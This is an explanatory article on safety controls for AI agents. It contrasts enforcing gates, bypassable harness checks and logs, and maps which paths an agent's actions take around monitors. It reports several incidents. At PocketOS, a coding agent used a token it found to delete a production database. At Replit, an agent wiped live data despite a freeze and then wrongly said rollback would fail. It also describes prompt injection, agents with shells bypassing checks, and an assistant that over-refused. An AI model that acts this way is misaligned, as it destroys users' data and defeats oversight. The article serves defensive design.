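# Enforcing gates and advisory logs in AI agent safety tools

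## What separates a control that stops an action from one that only records it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools over several steps. Agents issue refunds, delete files, send email and change database records. Vendors sell products to keep them safe under many names, including sandboxes, permission rules, approval prompts, gateways, guardrails and audit logs. Some of these products can prevent a bad action outright, some can prevent it only if it passes through them, and others record it for a person to read afterwards. The names don't reliably indicate which products do which, so classifying them has to start with the path an action takes and the points where something could stop it.

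### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. Developers make it act by wrapping it in a harness, the program that runs the model, passes its requests on and returns the results. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes the harness as the layer that turns text generation into action. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run that tool with particular arguments. Ordinary software handles everything after that. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence, in which the application executes the code between the model's request and its final reply.

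In a hypothetical shop, the customer-service agent may refund at most $100. A customer writes in about a torn coat that cost $400. The harness sends the message to the model along with a description of the refund tool, and the model outputs a call to that tool with the order number and the amount, 400. At this point the refund is only a few lines of text in the shop's server memory. The harness reads them, builds a request to the shop's payment processor and attaches a credential (here a secret API key) that proves the request comes from the shop. The processor checks the key, sends $400 to the customer's card and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model so it can write a reply.

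The processor is the system of record here, meaning the system that holds the authoritative data or carries out the action. The refund takes effect only when the processor carries it out. For customer records, the system of record is a database, and for files on a local disk, it is the operating system.

Protecting the credential matters as much as checking the call, because the processor will accept a valid request from any program that holds the key. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* described an early design of its hosted agent service in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads to redirect it, could expose the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials out of reach of the sandbox, the walled-off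 environment where the generated code runs. For custom tools, a proxy now fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the outside call, so the harness never handles the credential.

### One limit in four places

The shop's owner could put the $100 limit in at least four places, and the easiest is a sentence in the prompt telling the model never to refund more than $100. If the model follows it, the customer gets a smaller refund or a referral to a manager. If the model outputs a call for $400 anyway, perhaps because the customer's letter was persuasive, the harness forwards the call and the processor pays, because no component checks the amount against the limit.

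A programmer could add that comparison to the harness. The code would check the amount before building the request, and for a refund of 400 it would return an error to the model and send no money. But the check covers only the refund tool. If the agent also has a general tool for running commands, and that tool can read the API key, the agent can bypass the check and send a refund request to the processor. The person running the agent can also comment out the check and forget to restore it.

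Suppose instead that the processor lets the owner attach a cap to the key. When the $400 request arrives, the processor rejects it, whether it came from the refund tool, a script the model wrote or a member of staff using the same key.

The harness could instead log the time, the order, the amount and the agent's name, and let the $400 go out. Someone who reads the log on Monday can fix the prompt, but might not get the money back.

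The processor's cap is an enforcing gate, a control that must allow a given action before the action can take effect. The check in the harness is a bypassable control. It can block actions that pass through it, but the agent or the operator (the person running the agent) can go around it or switch it off. The log is a record-only control, which produces evidence of an action but cannot stop it.

The sentence in the prompt belongs to none of these classes. It influences what the model tries to do but has no effect on what happens after the model tries it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers can leave standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the documentation says the model treats as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence,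 and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor keeps an agent's actions within a written contract whatever the model proposes, provided the monitor intercepts the effects of those actions and reads them correctly. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. An instruction, by contrast, depends entirely on the model following it. It is still worth writing, since a model that rarely attempts a $400 refund leaves fewer attempts for the other controls to handle.

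A component can inspect every action without being able to stop any of them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, which is observing an action and evaluating it against policy, from enforcement, which is blocking the action, changing it or rolling it back. For example, a dashboard that checks every refund in a shop and marks those over $100 in red, a second after the processor has paid them, performs mediation but not enforcement.

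### The reference monitor

The standard test for an enforcing control comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a user who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs. An AI agent with a command line and a working login is in much the same position.

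The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If designers have to suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

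The report applied the test to a Honeywell mainframe, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the register's check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system itself also failed as a monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

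A refund cap does well on size because it only compares two numbers, and a reviewer can read that code in a minute. The shop still has to trust the processor's surrounding code. If the control is instead a second language model that judges whether a refund seems reasonable, a reviewer can't check it by reading it this way.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) stated, as a design principle called complete mediation, that the check must always run: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They included start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier verdict, since the authority may have changed. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) listed complete mediation among the principles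 that "failed to thrive", though it counted least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job needs, among the staples of security practice.

Saltzer and Schroeder also declined to count features that only prevent mistakes as protection, and thought it wrong to claim that a system with nothing else provides any security. They are right about the shop's harness check if the agent may be following text planted by an attacker, but the check does exactly what the owner wants if the agent has simply misread a price. A control that can be bypassed can still be useful against accidents, as long as nobody relies on it for anything more.

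### Five questions for any control

The requirements give a buyer five questions to ask about any agent control. The answers for the shop's $100 limit are below.

| Question | Check in the harness | Cap at the payment processor | Line in a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the decision happen? | In the shop's own program | In the system that moves the money | Nowhere |
| Does every route to the effect cross it? | Only calls to the refund tool do | Every refund made with the capped key does | Only refunds that the logging code handles |
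| Who can switch it off? | Anyone, or any agent, able to edit the harness or its settings | Whoever holds the processor's administrator login | Whoever can change the logging code |
| What happens when it fails? | Depends on the code: an error may skip the check or drop the refund | If the cap is part of processing a refund, no money moves | The refund goes through unrecorded |
| Does it act before the effect? | Yes | Yes | No; even a line written first leaves the refund free to proceed |

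*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a general rule that the location of an enforcement boundary determines which operations a control can see and which effects it can block. *Kairos* (2026) observes that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls sees only the actions that the agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", the monitor can miss a refund issued on line 40 of the script. Some tools also run before the operator's harness can intervene. Anthropic executes web search, web fetch and its hosted code tool on its own servers, and the operator's application usually receives the call and the result together, after the tool has run. A check in the operator's harness can then only record the call, although the operator still decides whether to enable the tool.

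Whether every route passes through the control depends mostly on how the system is wired. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which proposes an execution gate for agent frameworks, describes several ways to ensure that it does. Developers can put the gate at the single point where the framework invokes tools and take care to send everything through it. They can also scan their code for calls that bypass the gate, which catches accidents but misses calls that a program assembles as it runs and calls inside third-party libraries. The strongest method restricts the network, or intercepts traffic in the operating system's kernel, so that tool processes can reach only the gate. Within the channels it covers, this method doesn't rely on developers to route calls correctly.

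*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) specifies the conditions for releasing a high-risk AI action, but notes that any such specification must assume complete mediation, sole control of the necessary capability and the absence of other paths in the deployment. A vendor's checker can therefore work perfectly and still fail to stop an action if the customer's deployment leaves a way around it. Developers also misjudge their own coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim to mediate every path after a count found that only 43 of 59 were mediated.

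The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) never releases an action that policy denies, and it can add the credential to an approved web request itself, on the server side. If the shop moved its only refund key into a monitor like that, and neither the agent nor the staff running it could alter the monitor, a $100 check outside the processor would also be an enforcing gate.

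Somebody can always change a limit. The shop's owner, for example, can raise the processor's cap in a few clicks. The cap is still a gate as long as raising it requires a login that neither the agent nor its operator has. A control becomes easier to switch off when its settings are among the files the agent works on. Anthropic guards against one version of this problem in Claude Code, where a project's own settings files cannot turn off the sandbox's file restrictions, so a downloaded project cannot arrive with them disabled.

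A control fails open if actions proceed when it breaks or times out, and fails closed if they stop. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off until a user turns it on, fails open by default. If a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the operator chooses a setting that makes it exit instead. Failing open is tempting because failing closed delays every customer while the shop's limit service is down, including those owed $30.

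Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing what a program may do and refusing the rest. They noted that a mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and can go unnoticed for a long time.

Even the timing question has middle cases. *Kairos* argues that a monitor limited to allowing or blocking must either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through, because it often cannot tell from the proposed action alone whether the user would want it. Its design holds the action's effect in a staging area and releases or discards it later. The shop's agent could queue a $400 refund this way and carry on with other work, provided the monitor reports any refusal to the agent so that it does not proceed as though the customer had been paid. Rollback is a less certain case because it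 only works as a gate when the effect can be undone, as with a database change that has not yet been committed. Once money has reached someone else's account, the shop cannot undo the payment, and a rollback feature is closer to a way of seeking redress.

Recording an action after it takes effect is an established security practice called compromise recording. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the damage reveals the theft, and the owner of a stolen plan can draw up another. They noted that computer systems seldom relied on this method, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the internal records of tampering. A shop has the same problem if it keeps its refund log in a file the agent can edit.

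### A class describes a control and an effect together

The five questions can be answered only for a specific effect. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox, for example, as a boundary that the operating system enforces around the shell commands the agent runs. When the sandbox is on, and its exemptions and fallback to unsandboxed running are disabled, neither a shell command nor any process it starts can write to a file outside the permitted directories. The sandbox is therefore an enforcing gate for those writes. The agent's built-in file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox provides no control over changes they make to the same file.

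The sandbox also sends network traffic through a proxy that approves or refuses destinations, but Anthropic says the built-in proxy checks the requested hostname and does not inspect the encrypted contents. Docker warns that the network filter in its own agent sandboxes has the same limitation, so allowing a broad domain such as github.com lets the agent reach anything on it, including pages written by other users. Any isolation method that lets traffic out can leak data the agent can read, and Anthropic tells customers to review the limitations before relying on a sandbox as a "hard control".

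Suppose the shop runs its agent inside such a sandbox, approves the payment processor's domain, and leaves the API key, with no cap, where the agent's commands can read it. The agent sends the $400 refund as an encrypted request to an approved host, so the sandbox lets it through. The sandbox may still protect the customer database on the shop's disk from the same agent.

The processor's cap is just as narrow. It stops any single refund above $100 made with the capped key, but it allows four refunds of $100 unless the processor also counts a running total. It also doesn't stop the agent from deleting the order history.

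## What can the system of record enforce, and what does it miss?

The payment processor is a good place for the shop's refund cap because every refund ends there. The argument for putting a check where an action ends comes from network design and is older than AI agents.

### Why the check belongs at the endpoint

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark (1984), uses the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, the copying software may have a bug, the network may lose or garble a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. Designers can add a check at each of these points, or they can have the receiving computer read the finished file back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the sender's. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that only this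 final comparison establishes that the copy is right, and that designers need it however reliable the network becomes. The earlier checks then mostly save time by catching some errors before the whole file has to be sent again.

At MIT, relay computers connected several networks, and each link verified its packets. One relay had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data between its own buffers, a step that no link check covered. Programmers whose source code had passed through the relay had to compare it by hand with old printed listings.

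An agent's request also crosses several programs on its way to a database. A check in any of those programs can test only the request, while the database holds the current record and accepts or rejects the change. In a file transfer, either end can make the comparison. Here the sender is an agent that may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence, so the database has to make it.

Three years later Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), described how such a check should work for business records. Military security rules of the time dealt mainly with who could read a secret. Companies worried more about fraud and error in their accounts, so Clark and Wilson took two rules from accounting. Under the first, staff can change data only through approved procedures, each of which leaves the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping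 does by matching every entry with a balancing one. Under the second, separation of duty, no one person can complete a transaction alone. For a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods and record the invoice, and payment should go out only once those steps are complete.

The computer keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and whoever approves a procedure may not run it. In a shop built this way, an agent would have no general access to the order database. It could run, but not alter, a stored refund procedure that looks up what the customer paid, compares the amount with the limit, makes both ledger entries and writes a log record. Separation of duty is harder to apply to agents. If one agent raises an order and a second approves it, but both log in with the same account, the database can't tell them apart and so can't enforce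 the separation.

### How the limits work

The most common limit is in the credential. When a program sends a request with a token, the server checks whose token it is, what it covers and when it expires, and refuses the request if any check fails. A token can cover one project or a whole account, and it can allow reading but not deletion.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security teams, describes how a company can issue such tokens to agents. Starting a task creates a token tied to the running agent and to the person who requested the work. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential meant for one resource and one kind of action, and the resource then decides whether to allow the request. The company can therefore refuse either when it issues the credential or when the agent uses it. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen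 or forgotten token can be used, but doesn't prevent misuse before it expires. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid elsewhere, and that revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way, so responders have to stop the agent and revoke its tokens.

Databases can also scope access. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, every connection logs in under a role, and an administrator grants each role privileges, such as reading the orders table or updating a single column of it. If the agent's role can only read, the database rejects any delete command sent under it. Row-level security adds a condition to a table, for example that an order's region must match the role's region. The database applies the condition to every query, so rows from other regions never appear in the results, and it can reject changes that would create such a row. If an administrator turns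 on row-level security without defining any conditions, queries from ordinary roles return no rows.

PostgreSQL doesn't apply the conditions to superusers or, by default, to the role that owns the table. Web applications often connect as the owner and use that one role for all their customers, so an agent that uses the application's connection is exempt too. Developers can create a separate role for the agent. They can also have the application pass the current customer's identity to the database, but that works only if the agent can't set the value itself.

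A team can apply the same rule to a code repository on a developer's machine or on the server. Suppose the team wants a colleague to review every change to the main branch, the version that goes to customers. A developer can install a hook, a script that Git (the standard tool for tracking code) runs on the developer's machine before it sends changes, and have it refuse any change aimed at the main branch. But the hook is a bypassable control, because Git doesn't copy hooks along with a repository, and anyone who can run Git on that machine, including an agent with a command line, can skip or delete them. The team can instead set the rule at a hosting service such as GitHub. That rule is an enforcing gate, because the server checks each change on arrival and rejects any that lacks the review.

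In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository, and planted instructions there tell it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent can propose changes but not merge them, and the repository's policies block unsafe ones, so the attack may waste some time but doesn't reach production. Much still depends on how the team sets those policies. If the required tests are in the same repository, the agent can propose weakening a test along with changing the code, and passing that test then proves little unless a person reviews both changes.

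A payment network can enforce a spending limit on an agent's purchases. The merchant sends a payment request over the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank checks it against the card's limits before approving or declining it. A company can give an agent its own card number with a $200 monthly limit, and nothing the agent sends to a merchant will raise that limit. Spending can still exceed the limit, because some merchants take payments offline and submit them later, and a final charge can be higher than the amount the bank approved.

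With delayed deletion, the request succeeds. The server marks the data as deleted and hides it, then erases it when a timer runs out. The owner can restore the data before then, but customers may lose service in the meantime. The delay prevents permanent loss if somebody notices in time and the credential used for the deletion can't also shorten the delay.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.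 Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

The agent had written rules, some from Cursor's prompt and some from PocketOS's project settings, and Cursor also advertised guardrails against destructive commands. One rule told the agent never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent quoted this rule and listed the principles it had violated, and Crane published the reply as a confession. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it is poor evidence of why the model deleted the volume. It is better evidence that the model had received the rules. The git rule didn't literally apply, since deleting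 a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command. A broader rule might have worked, but it would still have been an instruction that the model could disobey, and Crane likewise concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

To delete the volume, the agent needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains from the command line. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account scope, the widest level Railway offers, with access to everything in the account.

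Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that no Railway token could be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a separate login method for third-party apps. Customers can also limit a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. By Railway's account, Crane could have had a token for one project. But the job called for a token that could change domains but not delete storage, and nothing in Railway's list clearly matches that. The three kinds of token differ in how much of the account they reach, and Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for third-party apps.

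The deletion took one request and nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, as it would have for a deployment script. Railway's dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point to Railway's systems that lacked the delay (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway had built a suitable safeguard but attached it to only one of the two routes, which shows that complete mediation can fail inside the system of record as well as in front of it.

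The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane pointed to a line in Railway's documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old, and the company restored from it. On Saturday, as people arrived to collect cars, Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

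Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described it as apparently complete. Accounts that end with three months of lost data are therefore out of date. Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes, but Cooper counts from when the two of them connected. Crane had first messaged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion.

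Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, while Abdelwahab stressed that the interface had always run whatever an authenticated caller requested. Cursor's account is missing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and by 29 April ABC News had asked both companies for comment.

Railway changed its interface so that all deletions wait 48 hours, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. If those changes had been in place on 24 April, PocketOS might still have gone down, but Crane could have undone the deletion without waiting for Railway. Railway also promised to review how it presents token scopes.

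Its post also promotes Guardrails, a feature that lets a workspace's administrators switch off certain actions for other members. At the time it covered only creating public Railway domains and opening public network proxies, so it wouldn't have prevented a volume deletion. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's remote tool server, which uses short-lived tokens for projects the customer selects and leaves none on disk. Crane had warned against that server, arguing that it used the same permission system as the rest of Railway. If PocketOS had used only the server, the agent wouldn't have found a long-lived key in a file. But the server doesn't protect a customer who has also left an old token where an agent can find it.

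### Separate databases at Replit

A similar loss occurred in July 2025 at Replit, a service on which people build and host applications by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Like the rules at PocketOS, the freeze was an instruction. The database had no restriction to enforce it, and the agent could write to the live data while developing the application.

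Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases. An agent building an application then works in the development database, and a command that empties it doesn't affect customers' records. This prevents this kind of accident better than a delay does, because the agent has no route to the live data and nobody has to notice a mistake within 48 hours. But PocketOS also had a separate staging environment, and its agent reached production with a token that worked in both. Separation protects the live data only if none of the credentials the agent can find in development gives access to production.

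### Rules the database can't express

PocketOS and Replit lacked rules that are easy to set in a hosting service or a database, such as one that stops a development task's account from deleting production data. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, needed a rule that it could not express in its database.

*Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes Ocean, the firm's assistant, which answers employees' questions about staffing, projects and other company data. The model writes a database query, a tool runs it, and the model composes an answer from the result. In the first version, the tool accepted any single query that read data and rejected commands that changed it. Much of the data was already open to the whole company. Then the firm moved peer reviews into the same application, and its chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. The developers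 tested this on a demonstration dataset by asking plainly for active review assignments, including the feedback and score fields. Ocean returned the written feedback and the scores, and also the reviewers' names, which the request hadn't mentioned. Nobody had tricked the model, and the read-only rule had worked as designed, since the query changed no data.

The application's Ruby code checked what each employee was allowed to read whenever they used the ordinary screens, but Ocean queried the database directly and bypassed those checks. Row-level security is the usual solution, but the application ran on SQLite, which has neither per-user roles nor row-level security. Platonov and Turner add that rebuilding the permissions inside a database would have duplicated business rules that already existed in Ruby.

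The developers put the check in the application code instead. For each table, a developer declares which rows and columns Ocean may return to the current user. For peer reviews, it may return only the assignments where the user is the reviewer, with identifiers and dates but no scores or feedback. Ocean can't read tables without a declaration. The model can still write free-form queries for tables that are fully open. A parser identifies every table in a query, and if any is restricted, the tool refuses the query and directs the model to a second tool that applies the declared limits. When the developers repeated the test, no tool result contained the scores or feedback. As long as these tools are Ocean's only route to the data, the check is an enforcing gate for Ocean, even though it runs outside the database. It wouldn't stop someone who had a copy of the database file.

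The restricted tool is less flexible than free-form queries because it supports only exact matches and simple sorting. A question that combined reviews with project history took at least six tool calls. Ocean also became too cautious. When asked for all the reviews happening in the company, it answered that it had no tool to see them. The developers fixed this by explaining in its prompt that "all" meant all the rows the user was allowed to see. Fourteen tests with live model calls now check how Ocean behaves inside the boundary, and ordinary software tests check the boundary itself.

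### A valid credential for an unwanted action

Platonov and Turner classify Ocean's original fault as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write in the directory where the system kept its billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The usual remedy is to make each request carry the permissions of the person behind it, as Ocean's new tools do.

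That remedy wouldn't have helped PocketOS. Crane was entitled to delete the volume, so an agent with exactly Crane's permissions could have deleted it too. Railway received a valid token but had no evidence of whether Crane wanted the volume deleted.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent's action may satisfy every technical limit and still be wrong. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which isn't part of processing invoices. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and a conventional program would stop because its rules didn't cover the case. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval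 for new commitments.

The difficulty is turning a task into rules a server can check. "Process this month's invoices" has to become a set of permitted operations. A list of forbidden operations would block the subscription renewal only if someone had thought to include it. A list of allowed operations, the default that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, doesn't require that foresight. If the payment system pays only invoices that match an existing purchase order, it rejects the renewal, which has none. It also rejects legitimate invoices that arrive without a purchase order, and a person has to deal with those.

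The guide also suggests comparing deployments by their maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. For PocketOS's agent, that included immediately deleting any volume in the account, although Crane had meant the token only for managing domain names.

### Administrators, operators and the cost of narrow scopes

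An agent often runs under the login of someone who can change the rules. A repository's administrators can usually lift its branch protection, and a database superuser can remove or bypass a row-level condition. In a small company, the developer who starts the agent may have all of these powers. Clark and Wilson's rule that no one may both approve a procedure and run it is hard to follow with three employees. Giving the agent its own account without administrator rights partly separates these roles, provided the agent can't read files containing the developer's own credentials.

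The company that operates the system of record can also make mistakes. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund, and replication across regions didn't prevent the loss. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored there without its third-party backup. Giving the fund's own staff or agents a narrower token wouldn't have prevented the deletion, since neither had requested it.

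Narrow permissions take work, and people under pressure skip it. Evil Martians had to decide what Ocean could return from each table. The developers first built a design that generated a separate lookup tool from each permission rule, then deleted most of it because it was harder to audit than the rules it was meant to protect. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives.

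A team with little time can start with the effects it couldn't reverse, such as deleting live data and its backups or paying an outside account. OpenAI's guide puts reading sensitive data in the same group, because a disclosure can't always be undone. Ocean's developers at first restricted what the assistant could change and assumed they didn't need to restrict what it could reveal.

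## How many of an agent's actions does a control see?

When a payment processor or a database can't express the rule a company wants, the company has to put the check in the harness, in a gateway between the harness and its tools, or in the operating system of the machine where the agent runs. The choice matters because an agent with a command line can act in many ways. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) listed those ways in *guardscope* and tested which ones several working controls check.

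### Fifteen paths to an effect

Suppose the shop's agent tries to delete an old file of exported orders. It could call the harness's file tool, run a delete command in a shell, start a background script that deletes the file an hour later, or schedule the deletion with the machine's scheduler. Each method deletes the file, but a check on shell commands would examine only some of them.

Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 such paths, in nine families, by studying how real harnesses carry out actions. AI models helped them propose and review candidate lists, and the final list is not guaranteed to be complete. In the table below, "harness controls" are the harness's own permission rules or a policy engine that runs inside the harness program.

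| Family | Path | What checks it outside the operating system's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| In-process | A tool changes only the harness's own memory | Harness controls |
| In-process | The harness's own code works on files or opens connections | Nothing |
| Spawned processes | A subprocess finishes within its tool call | Harness controls |
| Spawned processes | A background process outlives its tool call | Nothing |
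| Network egress | The harness or a subprocess connects directly to an outside address | Nothing, though a network block can stop it |
| Network egress | A helper program on the same machine acts or passes data on | Nothing |
| Remote tool-server call | The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | Gateways and harness controls |
| Local tool-server call | The harness calls a tool server through a child process's input and output | Harness controls, and a gateway if local calls go through it |
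| Local tool-server call | The harness uses another local channel, such as a Unix socket | Harness controls, and a gateway if local calls go through it |
| Nested tool-server call | A tool itself calls a tool server | A gateway, if the inner call goes through it |
| Delegation | The harness passes work to another agent | Either, if the second agent shares or inherits the checks |
| Deferred execution | A scheduler or container service runs a job later | Nothing |
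| Non-dispatch channels | The harness acts on the model's output without a tool call | Nothing, though a network block can stop any resulting connection |
| Non-dispatch channels | The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool, such as a document | A gateway, if it evaluates such requests |
| Non-dispatch channels | A tool server sends a request back to the harness | Nothing |

The check on a tool call covers a subprocess that finishes before the call returns. A background process keeps running after the call returns, and no check on tool calls examines what it does next. A scheduled job is even harder to check, because a separate program runs it, outside the processes that the harness started.

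### Eight places for a control

Toyoda and colleagues compare eight deployments, one of which has no control. Three put a gateway in front of the tool servers, the programs that supply tools to the harness. The simplest gateway handles only servers that the harness calls over HTTP. A stricter version also blocks other outbound connections, and the strictest also routes calls to local tool servers through the gateway. Three more work inside the harness. One uses the harness's permission rules, another combines those rules with a gateway, and the third uses a policy engine that runs when the harness dispatches a tool.

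The last deployment puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network.

An action is "checked" if it crosses the control's enforcement point, "prevented" if a mechanism outside the control's policy, such as a network block, stops it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. These labels describe only coverage. A control with a badly written policy can check an action it should block and still allow it. A network block may be an enforcing gate even though it "checks" nothing.

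By this analysis, the HTTP gateway checks one of the 15 paths, or three if local tool servers are routed through it. Harness permissions check five. A kernel control could check 13. It doesn't detect a tool that changes only the harness's memory, and it catches a scheduled job only if it also monitors the program that runs the job. These counts leave out cases that depend on how a customer sets up the deployment.

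A control placed anywhere outside the kernel misses five paths: the harness's own file and network operations, local helper programs, background processes, scheduled jobs, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Toyoda and colleagues still classified more products as gateways, which sit outside the kernel, than as any other type.

Adding a gateway to harness permissions leaves the count at five, because the harness checks each HTTP tool call before the gateway receives it. The gateway adds detail, such as the request's headers. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but no coverage. That is right for the five escaping paths, since a second check on tool calls can't catch a background process that makes none. It is too strong as a general rule, because a network block would stop direct connections that harness permissions miss.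 Their table also lists a nested tool call as possibly checked by a gateway alone but as bypassed when harness permissions are added, and they don't explain the difference.

The entry for the harness's own file operations uses Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as its example, but Claude Code applies permission rules to those tools. Buyers should check how their particular harness handles these operations.

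### What the tests found

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues fed the harness a fixed script of 15 actions under each deployment, with no language model involved, so that every run attempted the same actions. Before each run, the framework sent one action that the policy had to refuse and waited until the refusal took effect and appeared in the control's log. Otherwise, the agent would have appeared to bypass a control that was still starting up.

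A separate sensor, Tracee, recorded events in the kernel, and the framework compared this record with the control's log. If the control reported refusing an action, the framework confirmed that the action did not appear in the kernel record.

The HTTP gateway, a module of Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, checked only HTTP tool calls, and its results were the same on a second, independently written harness. The network block stopped two direct connections. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and credential access, took effect without a policy check.

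For the kernel, the test used ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls, because a kernel control checks a channel only where its developers have attached a hook, a piece of code that runs when a given event occurs. It also missed one network message sent by UDP, a documented gap. The 13 paths are thus an upper limit for a kernel control, and a product can check far fewer. On these 15 actions, ActPlane and harness permissions together would have missed only the UDP message.

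The results for spawned processes don't obviously fit the analysis. According to the table, harness controls check a subprocess, but the process-starting actions went unchecked in every test of those controls. Toyoda and colleagues say that their 15 actions cover four paths: the harness's own operations, direct connections, HTTP tool calls and one kind of local tool call. The subprocess path is one of the other 11, which rest on analysis alone. They don't say which path the process-starting actions belong to. They may have treated a process that harness code starts without a tool call as one of the harness's own operations, which would reconcile the results with the analysis.

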